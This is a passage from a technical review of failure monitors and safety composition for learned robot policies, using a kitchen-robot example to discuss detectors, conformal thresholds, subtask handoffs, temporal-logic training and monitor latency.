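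This check misses a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing, so Sentinel also uses a VLM to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The researchers tested both checks on two simulated robots closing a box, where most failures were erratic, and on a real robot pushing a chair.

| Check | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
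|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing plans | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VLM | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In further simulated tests where the robot mostly failed smoothly, the check for changing plans found only 44% of failures, while the check and the VLM together found 93%. The VLM was GPT-4o in the table's tests and either GPT-4o or Claude in the further tests. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which may be acceptable when a robot has stalled, but not when it is about to hit something.

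*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks. The network turns the VLA's internal features, the numbers the VLA computes just before producing an action, into a failure score in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks not seen in training, the better version had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.739 for the best alternative. This is evidence that different tasks share some signs of failure, but a detector with this AUC still makes many errors.

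Each run in the training data has a single label, success or failure. If the kitchen robot dropped the chicken at step 860, all the normal steps before it would also be labeled failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) argues that this obscures the brief signs of failure. Its method finds those signs by comparing actions within and between runs, so nobody has to label individual steps.

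Collecting failed runs can also be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't require any. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. The first measures how far the VLA's features are from those in its training data, allowing for their normal variation. The second measures how much overlapping action chunks differ, divided by the speed of the movement, because a one-centimetre change matters more in a slow, precise movement.

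The researchers tested the monitor with two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy per task. Its average precision, for which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each call to the VLA. Combining the two scores usually made the monitor more dependable, but on a long kitchen task with $\pi_{0.5}$, disagreement between chunks scored 0.99 alone and 0.74 when combined with the other score.

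A monitor that ignores subtasks can still react to their boundaries. When the kitchen robot's instruction changes from "place the chicken in the pan" to "grasp a clean bowl", the new chunk of actions should differ from the rest of the old one. Seligmann and colleagues smooth the second score so that each new reading counts for a tenth of it. One correct change of subtask would have little effect, but a label that keeps switching could raise the score enough to cause an alarm.

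### Context from the movement itself

Some monitors adapt to what the robot is doing without needing the name of the subtask. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the current action chunk to calculate which part of the camera image the arm is about to pass through. The monitor predicts how that region should look, discounts changes caused by the robot's own movement, and raises an alarm only if an unexplained change persists. In the kitchen, a hand resting beside the cutting board would matter while the arm reached for the chicken, but not while it moved towards the bowl.

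The test used 400 short recordings from two real tasks, folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. Each recording had no disturbance, an object outside the arm's path, a brief obstruction in the path, or a lasting one. Only a lasting obstruction called for an alarm. *PATCH* had the best balance between detecting these obstructions and avoiding false alarms. A monitor that looked for unusual combinations of images and actions missed many lasting obstructions, because its score could stay steady when an obstacle entered the arm's path.

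*PATCH* also receives the identity of the policy in use. On a robot with a separate policy for each subtask, this would serve as a subtask label, so the monitor is not completely independent of such labels.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object resembles those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well positioned to grasp it. A small network learns to change the weights of these scores during the task, relying more on visibility during the approach and on grasp position near contact. The gripper blocks the view as it closes, so a monitor that always gave visibility a high weight would raise a false alarm at every grasp.

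Suppose the three scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 just before the gripper closes, and a weighted total of at least 0.5 counts as safe. Approach weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.46, which is below the threshold, while contact weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.81, which is above it.

The monitor then estimates the lowest total the policy will reach during the rest of the task. If the estimate is too low, the system changes the robot's next action to raise it. Ahmed and Begum trained the monitor in a simulated copy of the scene, using about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of the runs failed. In two tasks on a real arm, policies that had failed when disturbed succeeded consistently with the monitor's help. The safety claim applies only to conditions like those in the simulation, where objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees.

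### Conformal thresholds

Most of these monitors produce a score, so they need a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past runs. The designer records the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\delta$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. Kapoor and colleagues set thresholds for learned predicates in a similar way, but to limit missed detections rather than false alarms.

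With 50 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 49th smallest score. A new successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. The method does not limit the rate of missed failures, because the calibration data contains no failures.

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate also requires enough calibration runs. Agia and colleagues used only ten to calibrate the check for changing plans on the chair task. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 9%.

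A change of subtask doesn't break the guarantee by itself, but it can make the monitor much less useful. Suppose normal scores reach 8 while the kitchen robot grasps the chicken but only 3 while it places the chicken. A constant threshold has to be about 8 to avoid false alarms, so the monitor would miss a failure that scores 6 during placing.

*SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026), another failure detector for VLAs, use a threshold that varies with time since the start of the run. In the example, the threshold could be about 8 until step 500 and 3 afterwards. But if the robot needed a second attempt and was still grasping at step 600, a normal score of 7 would cause a false alarm. If the calibration runs included retries as often as new runs do, the threshold would allow for them and the guarantee would hold, but the monitor would be less sensitive. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold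 because their tasks vary too much in length for a time-based one.

Neither kind of threshold has a guarantee on a new task with different scores or timing. *SAFE* calibrates its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to unfamiliar ones, so its results on the unfamiliar tasks are experimental evidence and don't carry the conformal guarantee. *SAFECAST* (2026) changes the training and calibration data to make this kind of detector more reliable when conditions change.

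A designer could instead calibrate a threshold for each subtask. If each of the kitchen robot's four subtasks had a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate for the whole run could be as high as 20%. To keep the whole run at 5%, each subtask could have a rate of only 1.25%, which requires at least 79 successful runs for calibration. The calibration should also use the labels that the robot produces during operation, including its mistakes, because correcting them by hand would make the calibration runs differ from new ones.

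### How accurate do the labels need to be?

A detector that relies on labels can be better than a label-free one when the labels are right and worse when they are wrong. Suppose it detects a share $c$ of failures with a correct label and $w$ with a wrong one, and the label-free detector finds a share $f$. If the label is right for a share $p$ of failures, the two detectors are equally good when

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,w = f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{f-w}{c-w}$$

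For example, a detector for dropped chicken might find 95% of drops when it has the correct subtask label and 20% when it has a wrong one, while a detector that uses no label might find 80%. The two detectors find the same share of drops when the fraction of correct labels is $(0.80-0.20)/(0.95-0.20) = 0.80$. If fewer than 80% of the labels are correct, the label-free detector finds more drops.

This calculation assumes that both detectors have the same false-alarm rate, that all wrong labels are equally harmful, and that whatever makes a label wrong, such as a blocked camera, doesn't also make a drop harder to detect. The result depends strongly on how well the detector works with a wrong label.

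| Drops detected with a wrong label | Label accuracy needed to match the label-free detector |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 40% |

The first row corresponds to a rule like R3, which does not apply at all when `placing` is wrongly false.

How many failures a detector catches depends on how accurate the subtask labels are at the moment of failure. A robot's labels might be right at 98% of all steps but for only 70% of drops, because drops tend to happen near the boundary between grasping and placing. The detector in the example would then find $0.70 \times 95\% + 0.30 \times 20\% = 72.5\%$ of drops, fewer than the label-free detector.

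Yasar and Alemzadeh's suturing results suggest a much lower break-even accuracy for surgery. If we treat AUC as a simple average over correct and wrong gesture labels, which is only roughly true, their figures imply an AUC of about 0.70 when the label is wrong. That is barely below the 0.71 with no gesture information, so the break-even accuracy would be about 7%. Rounding in the published figures could raise it to about 40%, still far below the classifier's 84.5%.

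Wrong labels probably did little harm there because different gestures can involve the same errors. For example, letting the needle holder go out of view is a frequent error in two of the most common gestures. A kitchen robot's subtasks may share fewer errors. An open gripper is normal while the robot approaches the bowl but a serious error while it carries the chicken.

### Task failures and safety violations

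Most of the monitors for learned policies described here predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will break a safety rule.

| Event in the kitchen | Task fails? | Rule broken | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops beside the cutting board | Yes | None | VLM check of progress |
| The gripper moves smoothly over the lit burner | No | R1 | Step check of the gripper's position |
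| The unwashed gripper picks up the bowl | No | R2 | Monitor automaton |
| The arm jerks and drops the chicken short of the pan | Probably | R3 | Check for changing plans, and R3 itself |

Monitors designed to detect failure could easily miss the second and third events, because the robot's plan is steady, it is making progress, and the scene may look like its training data. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss failures in which the policy's features and actions stay consistent, and warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

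Calibrating on successful runs can make this worse, because a run can succeed and still break a safety rule, as in Peng and colleagues' tests. The monitor would then treat the violation as normal. A developer can remove the unsafe runs first, but that requires a separate check for rule violations. Even then, a monitor that reads a VLA's features may be unable to detect a breach of R2. Most VLAs use only the current observation, so their features may contain no trace of the contact once the chicken is out of the gripper.

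The surgical monitors detect something between the two. The errors they look for include needing several attempts to position a needle, which may waste time without hurting anyone. Yasar and Alemzadeh point out that not every erroneous gesture leads to harm, and they did not grade errors by severity.

A wrong subtask label also matters more for some types of check than for others. A learned detector can use the label to classify behavior as normal or abnormal, so a wrong label can change its output. R1 and R2 depend only on positions, contacts and washes, so a monitor can check them at every step regardless of the label.

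## If every subtask is safe, is the whole task safe?

A task can be unsafe even if every subtask is safe. The kitchen robot can pass a separate safety test on each of its four subtasks and still break R2 when it runs them in order. This can happen if a developer starts every test with a freshly washed gripper.

| Subtask | What the gripper touches | R2 when tested alone | R2 in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
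| Grasp the raw chicken | Raw chicken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Place the chicken in the pan | Raw chicken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Grasp a clean bowl | The bowl | Satisfied | Broken at step 1,350 |
| Set the bowl down | The bowl | Satisfied | Already broken |

The robot makes the same movements in both cases, but in the full run it starts the third subtask with a contaminated gripper. A test result applies only to the kinds of state in which the tests began. It carries over to a sequence if the previous subtask leaves the robot in such a state. For R2, the state must include the open obligation that a monitor automaton would store.

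Physical differences in how a subtask starts matter too. A robot that never drops a well-gripped chicken may still drop one that it picked up by a corner in the previous subtask.

### Combining success rates and violation rates

If a task has ten subtasks and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, or 60% for the whole task. The exact rule, where $S_i$ means that subtask $i$ succeeds, is

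$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_{10} \mid S_1,\dots,S_9)$$

The chance of completing a task with ten subtasks is the first subtask's success rate multiplied by the success rate of each later subtask, measured from the states that earlier subtasks leave behind. If all ten rates are 95%, the robot completes the whole task in 60% of runs. If the first subtask succeeds 95% of the time but the other nine succeed only 80% of the time from those states, it completes the whole task in 13% of runs.

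*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), on a robot system for simulated kitchens, uses the same multiplication as a rough reference. Its VLA completed 80% of single-skill tasks. If subtasks were independent, that rate would mean 33% success on a task with five subtasks and 4% on one with 15. A robot that can retry a failed subtask should do better.

Violation rates add instead of multiplying. If $V_i$ means that the robot breaks a rule during subtask $i$, then

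$$P(V_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_{10}) \le P(V_1) + \dots + P(V_{10})$$

If ten subtasks each have a violation rate of at most 1%, the whole task therefore has a rate of at most 10%, even if the violations are not independent. But each 1% limit must hold in the actual sequence. In the kitchen, all four subtasks have a violation rate of zero when tested separately, yet the full run breaks R2 every time. The violation rate of "grasp a clean bowl" is 0% when the gripper starts clean and 100% when it starts contaminated.

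A developer needs 299 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that a subtask's violation rate is below even 1%. To be 95% confident that all ten subtasks are below 1%, the developer needs 528 such runs of each subtask, and the runs have to start from the kinds of state that occur in the sequence.

### Skills tested alone and in sequence

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much the starting state matters in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. In a handoff, one subtask ends and the next starts from the state it left behind. The study used BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities, and versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained for skills such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door.

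To test a skill alone, the researchers restored the simulator to the moment when a human demonstrator had begun that skill. The robot then carried out only that skill, a VLM judged the result, and people reviewed the judgement.

In the full tasks, the same skills ran in sequence:

1. A planning program called a skill and gave it the objects' names, a step limit and a postcondition, which describes what the skill should achieve.
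2. The skill ran for 200 simulator steps, about seven seconds.
3. A VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the postcondition using images from the robot's head and both wrists.
4. If the VLM was confident enough that the postcondition held, the next skill started from whatever state the robot was in. Otherwise the skill continued until it reached its limit, usually 800 steps, or the program changed the plan.

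The skills did well alone.

| Skill | Successes when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

When the robot attempted the steps in sequence, it completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plans, over ten tasks with three runs each. It completed 50% of the four steps for turning on a radio, 46% of the eight steps for making microwave popcorn, and none of the 12 steps for hiding Easter eggs.

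Some of this drop is expected because each added step is another chance to fail. The skills succeeded in 90 of the 104 separate trials, or 87%. If every step in the ten plans succeeded at that rate and each run ended at its first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of the steps. It actually completed less than half that share, even though it could retry. The remaining gap is consistent with Rui and colleagues' explanation that the skills work less well from the states earlier skills leave behind.

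But the two tests also measured success differently. For the sequences, one person compared each video with the reference plan and gave no credit for a valid alternative. For the whole task, success depended on the simulator's goal conditions. The samples were also small, so six successes out of six, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of about 61%.

### A stricter check before the next skill

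Rui and colleagues also changed what counted as a completed movement. At first the robot only had to get to the right area. Under the stricter check, the object had to look close enough for the arm to reach. They ran each of the ten tasks once with each check.

| Result | Right area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Attempts to move to an object | 74 | 99 |
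| Failures to get close enough for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find the right object | 31 | 37 |
| Failures of grasping, placing or operating something | 61 | 58 |

The stricter check recorded more failures partly because it rejected positions that the looser one accepted. It also sent the robot back to move closer, and the robot could then turn on the radio. One extra success in ten runs could be chance, but the recording makes the reason clear.

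Even with the stricter check, the largest group of failures came from controlling the arm. In 31 of the 58 cases, the gripper reached the object but did not close on it or hold it. In 15, it reached a handle, switch or button but failed to operate it, and in 12, it put an object in the wrong place.

These causes come from the reasons the VLM gave. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 21 failure verdicts and confirmed 20, but did not check the causes. A robot stuck in one place can fail the same skill repeatedly, so a few bad handoffs could account for many of the failures.

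### Do failures gather at transitions?

Researchers often describe transitions between subtasks as the main weakness of robots on long tasks. *MobiAgent*, for example, lists a mismatch between one skill's final pose and the next skill's expected start as one of four kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their study of paired subtasks that failures concentrate at transitions.

This could mean that most failures happen after a handoff, or that a subtask is more likely to fail if it follows a handoff. Zhang and colleagues' own results contradict the first interpretation and support the second. They ran each of 19 pairs of simulated subtasks 20 times, always in the correct order and with perfectly timed boundaries. The counts of completed first subtasks in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

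| Method | Completed the first subtask | Completed both in order | Share of first completions followed by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 133 of 380 | 10 of 380 | 7.5% |
| Training with random changes to the start | 128 of 380 | 16 of 380 | 12.5% |
| Robot returned to its standard pose between subtasks | 121 of 380 | 36 of 380 | 29.8% |
| Training from states near the end of other subtasks | 173 of 380 | 69 of 380 | 39.9% |

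The original policy failed in 370 runs. In 247 of them, or two-thirds, it failed during the first subtask, before any handoff. But the failure rate rose from 65% in the first subtask to 92% in the second.

The high failure rate in the first subtask is surprising because $\pi_{0.5}$, the model behind this policy, completes about 83% of the benchmark's tasks when they appear alone. Scenes for paired tasks contain the objects for both subtasks, which may have caused some of the failures, but the experiment doesn't test this.

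Returning the robot to its standard pose between subtasks gives clearer evidence about handoffs. Completed pairs rose from 10 to 36 when only the robot's pose changed and the objects stayed where the first subtask had left them. An unfamiliar pose must therefore have caused many of the failures in the second subtask. Rui and colleagues could not run this test because their system could not restore a chosen starting state during a run.

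In the most successful method, Zhang and colleagues trained single subtasks from new starting points, using states from the late parts of successful demonstrations. These states contained realistic combinations of arm poses, object positions and contacts, which random changes often fail to produce. The new training also improved the first subtask, so better handoffs don't explain the whole gain. If the number of first completions had stayed at 133, the higher rate of continuing to the second subtask would have given about 53 completed pairs instead of 69.

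On a real robot, the same training raised average progress through 13 longer tasks from 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 means a completed task. This is weak evidence of an improvement because there were only five runs per task.

Training on complete sequences did not solve the problem. A policy trained this way on a limited set of combinations completed 40.0% of runs on those combinations but only 7.7% on new ones.

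The results of the BEHAVIOR-1K study are also mixed. Only 35 of the 130 failures under the stricter check (27%) were failures to get ready for the next skill. Rui and colleagues attribute the others to handoffs too, because the same skills usually worked alone. This is plausible, but a grasp that fails several seconds after the handoff could have other causes.

In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, the full system failed in 53 of 100 runs. The paper attributes 47 of these failures to manipulation, five to navigation or the robot's position, and one to planning. In some of the manipulation failures, the robot dropped an object while carrying it, well inside a subtask.

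### Resetting the robot between subtasks

*Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) describes a robot that repairs the handoffs between subtasks. It restores the pose that the next subtask needs and starts the VLA only when the scene is ready, for example when a drawer handle is between the gripper's fingers. In one simulated task, the robot opened and closed three drawers and put butter in the empty one. Harness VLA, which learned the task as a whole, never completed it within its allotted practice runs.

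A reset can help with the task without making it safe. If the kitchen robot returned its arm to a standard pose after placing the chicken, it would be better placed to grasp the bowl, but its gripper would still be contaminated, so it would break R2 more often. The return movement could also cross the lit burner, so a monitor would need to check it against R1.

### Controllers as funnels

Control theory has exact conditions for running one controller after another. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, studied a robot that bats a ball with a flat paddle. The robot had to move the ball past an obstacle and bring it to rest on the paddle. No single controller worked from every starting state, so the researchers combined several.

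Each controller acts like a funnel. From any state in its domain $D_i$, it brings the ball and paddle to its goal set $G_i$. One controller can hand over to the next if

$$G_i \subseteq D_{i+1}$$

so that every state in which the first can finish is one from which the second works. The designer builds the sequence backwards:

1. Start with the controller that reaches the final goal.
2. Find controllers whose goal sets lie inside its domain.
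3. Repeat the search from those controllers until the domains cover the required starting states.
4. During the run, use the controller closest to the final goal whose domain contains the current state.

Without noise, this sequence reaches the final goal from any state in any of the domains. It also avoids every obstacle, provided no obstacle overlaps the regions where the controllers operate. If something knocks the ball into another domain, that domain's controller takes over without a stored plan. In the kitchen, if the chicken slipped back onto the cutting board, the robot would be back in the domain of "grasp".

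The guarantee depends on three main conditions besides the absence of noise. The designer needs to know a region that lies safely inside each domain. A controller must never let the system leave that region before reaching its goal. And each goal set must fit inside the next domain.

Learned robot policies usually fail all three conditions. A VLA's domain depends on camera images, lighting and the positions of many objects, and no one can map it exactly. Successful demonstrations show that a skill can work from certain states, but not that it always works from every nearby state. Zhang and colleagues found that the second subtask rarely succeeded from states where the first had ended, which suggests that the third condition fails too.

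Enforcing R2 would also require the state to include contamination. Otherwise, "chicken in the pan, gripper empty" would lead to "grasp a clean bowl" even when the gripper is unwashed.

### Entry and exit conditions

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) allows subtasks to fail some of the time. It describes each subtask by its entry states, exit states, time limit and policy. A subtask meets its specification if, from every entry state, the robot has a probability of at least $p$ of reaching an exit state within the time limit.

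They also require the subtasks to fit together. For any two subtasks, either all of the first one's exit states are entry states of the second, or none are. Otherwise, the second subtask might be allowed after some successful endings of the first but not others.

A high-level planner then treats each subtask as a single action that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to failure. If the learned policies meet their specifications, the whole task succeeds at least as often as the planner predicts. For four subtasks in a fixed order with equal targets, a 95% success rate for the whole task requires a success rate of about 98.7% for each subtask.

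The method can set a lower target for a harder subtask and compensate with higher targets for other subtasks. If training falls short of a target, the method recalculates the targets or looks for a route that avoids the difficult subtask. In one test, Neary and colleagues moved trained policies to a new environment, and the method correctly predicted, without any new trials, that the policies would meet the overall target there.

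In the kitchen example, if the entry and exit conditions included the monitor automaton's state, the planner could not run "grasp a clean bowl" straight after "place the chicken". It would have to insert a wash between them, and if the robot had no wash subtask, it would find no valid plan.

The guarantee has two conditions that are hard to meet with a learned policy. First, the limit must hold from every entry state, and an average success rate doesn't establish this. Suppose a grasping policy always succeeds from 90% of its test states but only half the time from the other 10%. Its average success rate is 95%, but if the previous subtask always ends in one of the difficult states, the grasping policy succeeds only 50% of the time in the sequence. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier paper on the same framework, acknowledges that the rate from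 the worst entry state cannot be known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate it from sample runs.

Second, a subtask has to stop when it first reaches an exit state. For robots that can't observe the full state, Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops the subtask correctly. Success detectors and stop signals on real robots make mistakes, and the guarantee does not cover a robot that continues past an exit state or stops before one.

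The specification also has to count unsafe movements on the way to the exit as failures. In the paper's example, a robot crossing a maze fails the task if it touches lava. For R1, a designer would have to treat the burner zone the same way.

### Stable controllers and minimum dwell time

Switching between controllers can drive a system away from its target even when each controller is stable, meaning that it would always bring the system back towards the target if it ran alone. Each controller may reduce the error in a different way, and switching too often can undo that progress. One remedy is to set a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must run before the next switch.

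Suppose $V_i$ measures the error under controller $i$ and shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. When the system switches to controller $j$, the new measure $V_j$ may be up to $\mu$ times as large as the old one. After a controller has run for time $\tau$ and a switch has followed, the error is at most

$$\mu e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

times its earlier value. This factor is below 1 if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}$$

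With $\lambda = 0.5$ per second and $\mu = 4$, the dwell time must be more than 2.8 seconds. If each controller runs for four seconds, the error falls to at most 54% of its earlier value with each switch. If each runs for only two seconds, the bound on the error grows by 47% per switch. The system might still be stable, but this calculation can't prove it.

The result requires that all the controllers share a target and that the values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ hold wherever the system goes. The kitchen's subtasks have different targets, so the result does not prove that their sequence is safe. It is more relevant to a robot that keeps switching between two ways of holding the chicken steady over the pan.

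A VLA normally has no error measure that provably shrinks, so a designer has to find its dwell time by experiment. Safety stops should be exempt from any minimum dwell time, because a robot moving toward the flame can't wait 2.8 seconds to change controller.

### Training on temporal logic

Some methods build the rule into training, so that the policy receives an automaton's state as well as the robot's. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits a temporal-logic formula into a task part (what the robot must achieve) and a safety part (what it must avoid). It trains one option for each subgoal and penalizes the option for breaking a safety rule. A high-level policy then uses the task automaton to choose the order of the options.

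Under certain conditions, the resulting policy always completes the task and earns as much reward on average as the best policy that plans every action individually. Each subgoal must be a single state, and each option must always reach its subgoal from any starting state. To ensure completion, every step has a finite negative reward, and an episode ends only when the robot reaches its goal.

The guarantee covers the task but not the safety rules. If the robot can finish only by breaking a rule, the best policy breaks it and incurs the penalty. A kitchen robot with no wash option would therefore pick up the bowl with a contaminated gripper. Araki and colleagues point out that ending the run at the first violation would give safety priority, but the robot might then fail to finish.

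A learned policy is also unlikely to succeed from every starting state, as the handoff experiments show. The paper's own tests with continuous movement used small regions as subgoals, so they did not meet the single-state condition.

The framework offers a solution to the memory problem in R2. In its general form, each option learns what to do for every state of the safety automaton, and the system passes the current automaton state to the next option. The bowl option would then start with the information that the gripper was contaminated.

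*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) treats safety as a limit on which actions the robot may choose. For each action, ACQL learns to estimate the future reward and the lowest safety margin the robot will reach later in the run. The policy rejects actions whose safety estimate is too low and picks the remaining action with the highest reward estimate. The limits can change when the automaton moves to a new state.

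With a finite number of states and actions and suitable learning-rate schedules, training converges to the best policy, which breaks a safety rule only when this is unavoidable. This result is closer to what R1 and R2 need, but it describes unlimited training, not a robot after a fixed number of practice runs.

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with logical options and with reward machines, an earlier method that rewards progress through an automaton. They used a simulated moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The table gives the range of average success rates across the three robots.

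| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two places in order | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| Reach a place and always avoid a region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Avoid a region until reaching one place, then visit another | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Keep visiting two places and always avoid a region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

Logical options worked well on the first task but mostly failed when there was a region to avoid, even with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. Replacing ACQL's worst-step limit with a limit on total cost reduced its success rate on the tasks with safety rules from 75% to 5%.

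The averages hide large differences between training runs. On the third task, ACQL's 60% for the moving point is an average over five separately trained policies. The published spread implies that three succeeded in every trial and two in none. A developer therefore has to test the specific policy that will run on the robot, because another policy trained the same way may behave very differently.

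Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a robot arm between three places in a cabinet without hitting the walls or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated trials. They then ran it on a real arm in a matching cabinet but give no success rate for that test. The convergence proof doesn't directly cover any of these experiments, because the robots had continuous states and the policies used neural networks.

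### Subgoals trained one at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) turn a temporal-logic task into a series of smaller problems, each with something to reach and things to avoid. They train one policy to solve many such problems, so it can handle new combinations without further training. If the robot can't reach a subgoal within a time limit, it can switch to an alternative.

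The method treats avoidance as a hard constraint wherever the robot can still satisfy it. In states where a violation is already unavoidable, the training can only reduce its severity. A handoff could put the robot in such a state. For example, the kitchen robot might place the chicken safely but leave its arm where every path to the bowl crosses the lit burner.

A policy trained on one subgoal at a time has little reason to avoid ending a subtask in a state with no safe route to the next. ACQL has a similar weakness, since its reward estimate doesn't fully account for requirements beyond the current subgoals. A designer can address this by making such a route part of the exit condition.

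In *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall train two policies for each skill, one that takes the direct route and one that obeys the safety constraints. The system uses the direct policy and switches to the safe one when the direct policy's next action would break a constraint. Combining the skills needs no further training, but the guarantees assume that every action has a fully predictable result and that the environment stays the same after training. In a kitchen, a slipping grasp would violate the first assumption, and a person moving the bowl would violate the second.

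## How quickly can a monitor step in, and where can the robot stop safely?

A monitor can detect a hazard correctly and still act too late. Even a quick stop can leave the robot in an unsafe position, for example with its gripper above a flame.

### Adding up the delay

In the worst case, a hazard appears just after a check, and the monitor has to wait for the next one. The model that makes the check then needs time to respond. If the robot can't abandon an action chunk, it finishes the current one before the arm starts to brake. At speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, the arm travels

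$$d = v\,(t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{chunk}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table uses a speed of 0.25 metres a second.

| Monitor | Time to next check | Response | Rest of chunk | Travel before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 6 seconds | 6 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 1.88 m |
| Check at the kitchen run's boundaries | 10 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.88 m |
| Step check that can override the chunk | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | none | 0.03 m |

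With a deceleration of 1 m/s², braking adds about 3 cm in each case.

In the first row, waiting for the next check accounts for 1.5 m of the distance. A model ten times faster would save only 22 cm, and letting the monitor override the chunk would save 12.5 cm. The interval between checks should therefore be the first thing to shorten.

A robot can also stand still while the model responds. SurgeCount, the sponge-counting robot built by Kim and colleagues, does this for an average of 8.85 seconds at each call to the VLM. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 2.2 m in that time. Stopping makes the robot slower, however. The 20 trials needed 481 calls, so the arms waited an average of about three and a half minutes per trial.

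Freezing the arms during a call keeps the robot still while it waits for a response, but it can still move until the next check. In SurgeCount, that check can be up to a minute away, which is the time limit on a skill. If the robot kept moving during a call, a worst-case calculation would need the longest response time, not the average. SurgeCount's response times had a standard deviation of 5.31 seconds, so such a robot would need a time limit on the answer.

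### How long can a robot act without new images?

Developers often let robots execute 0.5 to 1 second of actions before using new images, because the robots then succeed more often. To find out why, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict 15 actions at a time in four simulated tasks in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They then varied the execution horizon, the number of those actions the robot carries out before the policy receives new images.

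The policies received only the two most recent frames. When trained on human demonstrations, they succeeded most often at an intermediate horizon, such as six actions in a furniture-assembly task. The researchers also trained policies on automated experts whose actions depended only on information available to the policy. Those policies did best at a horizon of one and mostly got worse as the horizon grew. When the researchers added human-like habits to the furniture expert, such as pauses of hidden length, longer horizons became useful again.

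Human demonstrators use memory, but a policy that receives only two frames has no record of how long the robot has paused or which of two plans it has started. In the simulated kitchen, some robots with short horizons switched between two nearby subtasks and completed neither. A longer action chunk keeps the robot on one plan for longer.

Another explanation is that a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to build up errors. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this in the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simpler automated expert did best at a horizon of four. With 200 or more, the effect was small.

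Giving the policies more past frames largely removed the need for long horizons. The researchers also tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag. They ran 20 trials in each setting.

| Frames of history | Pill, horizon 2 | Pill, horizon 4 | Pill, horizon 8 | Paper, horizon 2 | Paper, horizon 4 | Paper, horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
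| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

At a horizon of two, the extra history raised the number of successful trials on the pill task from 10 to 18, which is unlikely to be chance. The best results for two and eight frames are closer, with 15 and 18 successes on the pill task and 16 and 17 on the paper task. The evidence that short horizons can work well is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat long ones. Eight frames would be far too few for R2, because the gripper reaches the bowl 450 steps after it last touches the chicken.

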